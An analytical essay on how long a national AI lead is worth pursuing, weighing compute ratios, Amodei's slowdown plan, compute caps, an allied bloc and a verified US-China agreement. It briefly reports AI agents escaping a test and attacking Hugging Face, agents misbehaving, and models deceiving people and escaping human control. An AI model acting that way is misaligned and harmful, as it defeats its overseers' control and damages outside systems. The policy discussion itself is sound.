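A country can aim for a lead of three months, a year or ten years, rather than choosing only between racing for dominance and not racing at all. It should therefore weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each additional month.

Suppose that computing power drives AI progress and that both sides' capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's has recently. To be one month ahead, a country then needs about 8 per cent more computing power than its rival. It needs 58 per cent more to be six months ahead, 150 per cent more to be a year ahead, and more than six times as much as its rival to be two years ahead. The twelfth month of lead requires over twice as much additional computing power as the first, so a long lead is worth pursuing only if the later months are valuable too, which depends on what the lead is for.

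### How much lead each aim needs

Defence requires the smallest lead. Suppose a new model can find flaws in software, and defenders who get it first need three months to repair them. A three-month lead would then be enough, and a fourth month would only allow for delays. The American lead in cyberattack ability, which the British AI Security Institute put at 4 to 7 months, would already be long enough. A hospital that takes a year to install updates would still be exposed, but helping it update faster would probably cost less than lengthening the national lead by nine months. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something that the other can't detect, counter or recover from. By that standard, a country with good defences could be safe even if it were slightly behind.

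A leader that pauses for a month to do safety work uses up a month of its lead, so safety work could benefit from a much longer lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. Every month of lead is valuable for safety work, but today's lead is too short by either estimate.

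A lead can also give a country bargaining power. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails for AI because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it in second place permanently. A longer lead may therefore help only up to a point, after which an agreement gets harder to reach because the leader has more to give up and the rival has more to fear.

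Domination needs by far the longest lead, unless AI progress becomes explosive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that growth could reach tens of per cent a year and that the leaders' economies would far outgrow everyone else's within a decade. But if both economies grow by 30 per cent a year, a leader six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival is only 14 per cent richer. To be ten times as rich, it would have to be almost nine years ahead.

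### Amodei's case for slowing down

The most prominent proposal to use a lead for safety is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

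He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with regulators. Anthropic has committed itself to this step.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this coordination faces legal obstacles and would need government support.
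3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in them.

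His plan, as Bauschard summarises it, lets democracies acting alone give up only as much time as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He had already told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. If the lead is six months, the slowdown would be at least six months shorter than the year or two he wants.

The limit may be slightly too strict. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. If half of China's progress came from copying, a six-month American slowdown might shorten the US lead by only about three months.

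Amodei proposes lengthening the lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes him as saying that such measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

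This makes the plan partly a form of pursuit, even though its aim is safety. A government that wanted to dominate China would impose the same restrictions, so Beijing has little reason to trust the stated aim. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wants technological hegemony. That reaction makes the third step harder. Amodei (2026) nevertheless keeps both parts of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supporting talks with China and continued export controls while again rejecting a pause. He also proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

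### Is a Chinese lead as dangerous as he thinks?

Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects, much as Fearon does, that a better model doesn't by itself supply the minerals, factories and trained units that an army of drones needs.

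This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be harmless. China is strong in manufacturing and minerals, so its army might gain more from a six-month lead in AI than the American army would. That would support Amodei's conclusion, though he would still have to show that six months was long enough to overcome the other side's defences and nuclear weapons.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei's argument covers both possibilities. Bauschard argues more convincingly that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to strike first, perhaps against Taiwan. If so, a shorter lead might make America safer than a longer one.

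Other critics question Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the state-run *Global Times* that a company benefits when people regard its technology as decisive for national security, because it then becomes "strategic infrastructure". Both points are reasons not to let the leading companies decide by themselves how fast everyone may go, though neither shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

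### Whether more computing power can replace a lead in models

Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think any slowdown would hand China the advantage. Parrack (2026) answers them in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be safer and examines only how it would affect American security. The proposal is to run AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping its computing power, while companies continue to sell and use AI as widely as they like.

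Parrack mainly argues that America leads by only a few months in research but by several years in computing power, where it has about nine times China's capacity. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, China would need about 29 months to reach America's current level. Other estimates of the ratio are similar. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten, which it equates with a lead of one to two years.

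More computing power speeds up research because a laboratory can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so twice the computing power doesn't double the speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally good. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

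The rest of the advantage comes from using AI. Even with models no better than China's, America could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China puts half of its unit into research and one American project matches it, America has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If five American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 13 to one.

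Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slowdown would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft. However, the evidence about lost time comes mainly from one company, and a competitor that hurried and had no accidents would still end up ahead.

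The main weakness of the argument is that nine times the computing power has so far produced a lead of only a few months in models. Copying and distillation probably explain much of why the lead is so small. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over research, which is plausible, but followers will still be able to copy the results. Extra AI workers also need factories and equipment before they can produce much outside an office. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* makes the American advantage conditional on computing power and the race to AGI deciding the outcome.

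Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power and cap the share used for research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Under Parrack's assumptions, cutting the share from 64 per cent, the starting point in Larsen and Dean's example, to 15 per cent would roughly halve the speed of a company's research. That would use up the entire 1.9-fold advantage over a Chinese laboratory that had no cap.

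### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8. Any one of them could then match a Chinese project with half a unit by using 28 per cent of its capacity. If China pooled its whole unit, a company would need 56 per cent. That would leave much less room for a slowdown, but China would have no computing power left to run AI in its economy. The danger is greater if the American companies have less computing power than this. Much of the American total is in cloud data centres that serve other customers, and redirecting it to one laboratory might take a government order.

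Export controls could also fail. In testimony to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Suppose the controls collapsed and China's capacity grew fourfold a year while America's grew 2.5-fold. The ratio would fall from 9 to 5.6 after one year and 3.5 after two, and China would catch up in just under five years. America would probably notice in time to speed up again, although smuggling and rented computing power could hide part of the change. The collapse would also hurt America if it were racing, so it is only partly an objection to slowing down. But a country that has already used up its lead in models depends more on its lead in chips.

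The third danger is that America might lose its lead by accident. Wang thinks American laboratories are six to nine months ahead, while comparisons of public models often suggest three or four. If America slowed by six months and its true lead was three, it would end up three months behind. If its research was 1.9 times as fast as China's, it could catch up in a little over three months. But that speed assumes both countries have equally good AI. During an intelligence explosion, China's better AI could cancel America's advantage in computing power, and those three months might matter a great deal.

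Parrack therefore makes a good case for a slowdown of a few months, provided it begins early and is much shorter than the lowest estimate of the lead. The case is much weaker for a slowdown that lasts several years or starts in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A longer slowdown would also need Chinese restraint, which is the condition AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) sets.

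### A bloc that shares access

An alliance could make its members more secure without any one of them having to dominate. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also treats computing power as the democracies' main strength. In its favourable scenario, America gains a lead of 12 to 24 months because Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, acts against distillation and promotes exports of American AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

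Such a bloc would protect its members from an embargo or a shortage of computing power in one country. Members could also buy AI from each other instead of paying for separate national programmes. The bloc would do less to prevent an accident in a member country. It could also frighten China as much as an American lead would, especially if its members sought the majority of world output they would need to outgrow everyone else.

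The main drawbacks are lost trade with outsiders and weaker security. Suppose ten allied data centres hold copies of the best model, and each has a 3 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is 26 per cent. Keeping the model in one place and selling access over the internet would avoid most of that risk, but Washington could then cut off an ally during a dispute. Allies would want protection against this, such as control of supplies that America needs, and this protection would make America less dominant within the bloc.

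The bloc could also fail if its members find cheaper models elsewhere. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission, warned that inexpensive Chinese open models undercut American AI services and reduce the influence America would have as the world's supplier. Even large American companies use them, because they can run the models on their own servers without sending confidential data to a competitor. An ally might make the same choice, particularly if it had recently argued with Washington. The bloc therefore has to offer good prices and dependable access, because even a long lead in model quality can't fully compensate for high prices or unreliable access.

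### A verified agreement between rivals

The other route is for America and China to slow down together. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, such an agreement, called Plan A. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade of safety research. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

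Plan A would protect both countries from losing control of AI and each from the other gaining a decisive lead, which neither a bloc nor a national slowdown can do. But medicines and other benefits of superintelligence would come years later, America would have to give up much of its lead, and both countries would have to let inspectors into valuable facilities.

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips through audited sites. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still matter. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures imply, a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would run at about 12 per cent of full speed. Work that would take a year with all the chips would take about eight, which is less than the ten years the plan is meant to gain. This extrapolates a long way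 from Parrack's estimate, but it suggests that inspectors would have to find hidden projects within a few years. The plan allows about ten years before untrackable chips become feasible.

Building the verification tools would take another one or two years. The measured American lead would run out before then, though a cap like Larsen and Dean's might delay an intelligence explosion long enough to finish them. They don't expect that year of delay to be enough on its own, and want governments to use it to prepare an agreement such as Plan A.

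Even with good inspections, the two countries would still argue over who gets what. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. This disagreement is probably the most serious obstacle. Game models of cooperation can show that both sides would gain from restraint, but not how they should divide the gains. One compromise would let China catch up in stages as inspections succeeded, but each government would have to trust the other to keep to the later stages.

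Salib thinks America should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The threat might work if China believed that America would lift the restrictions once China signed. Lifland would instead begin with an American pause on AI research, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei already proposes.
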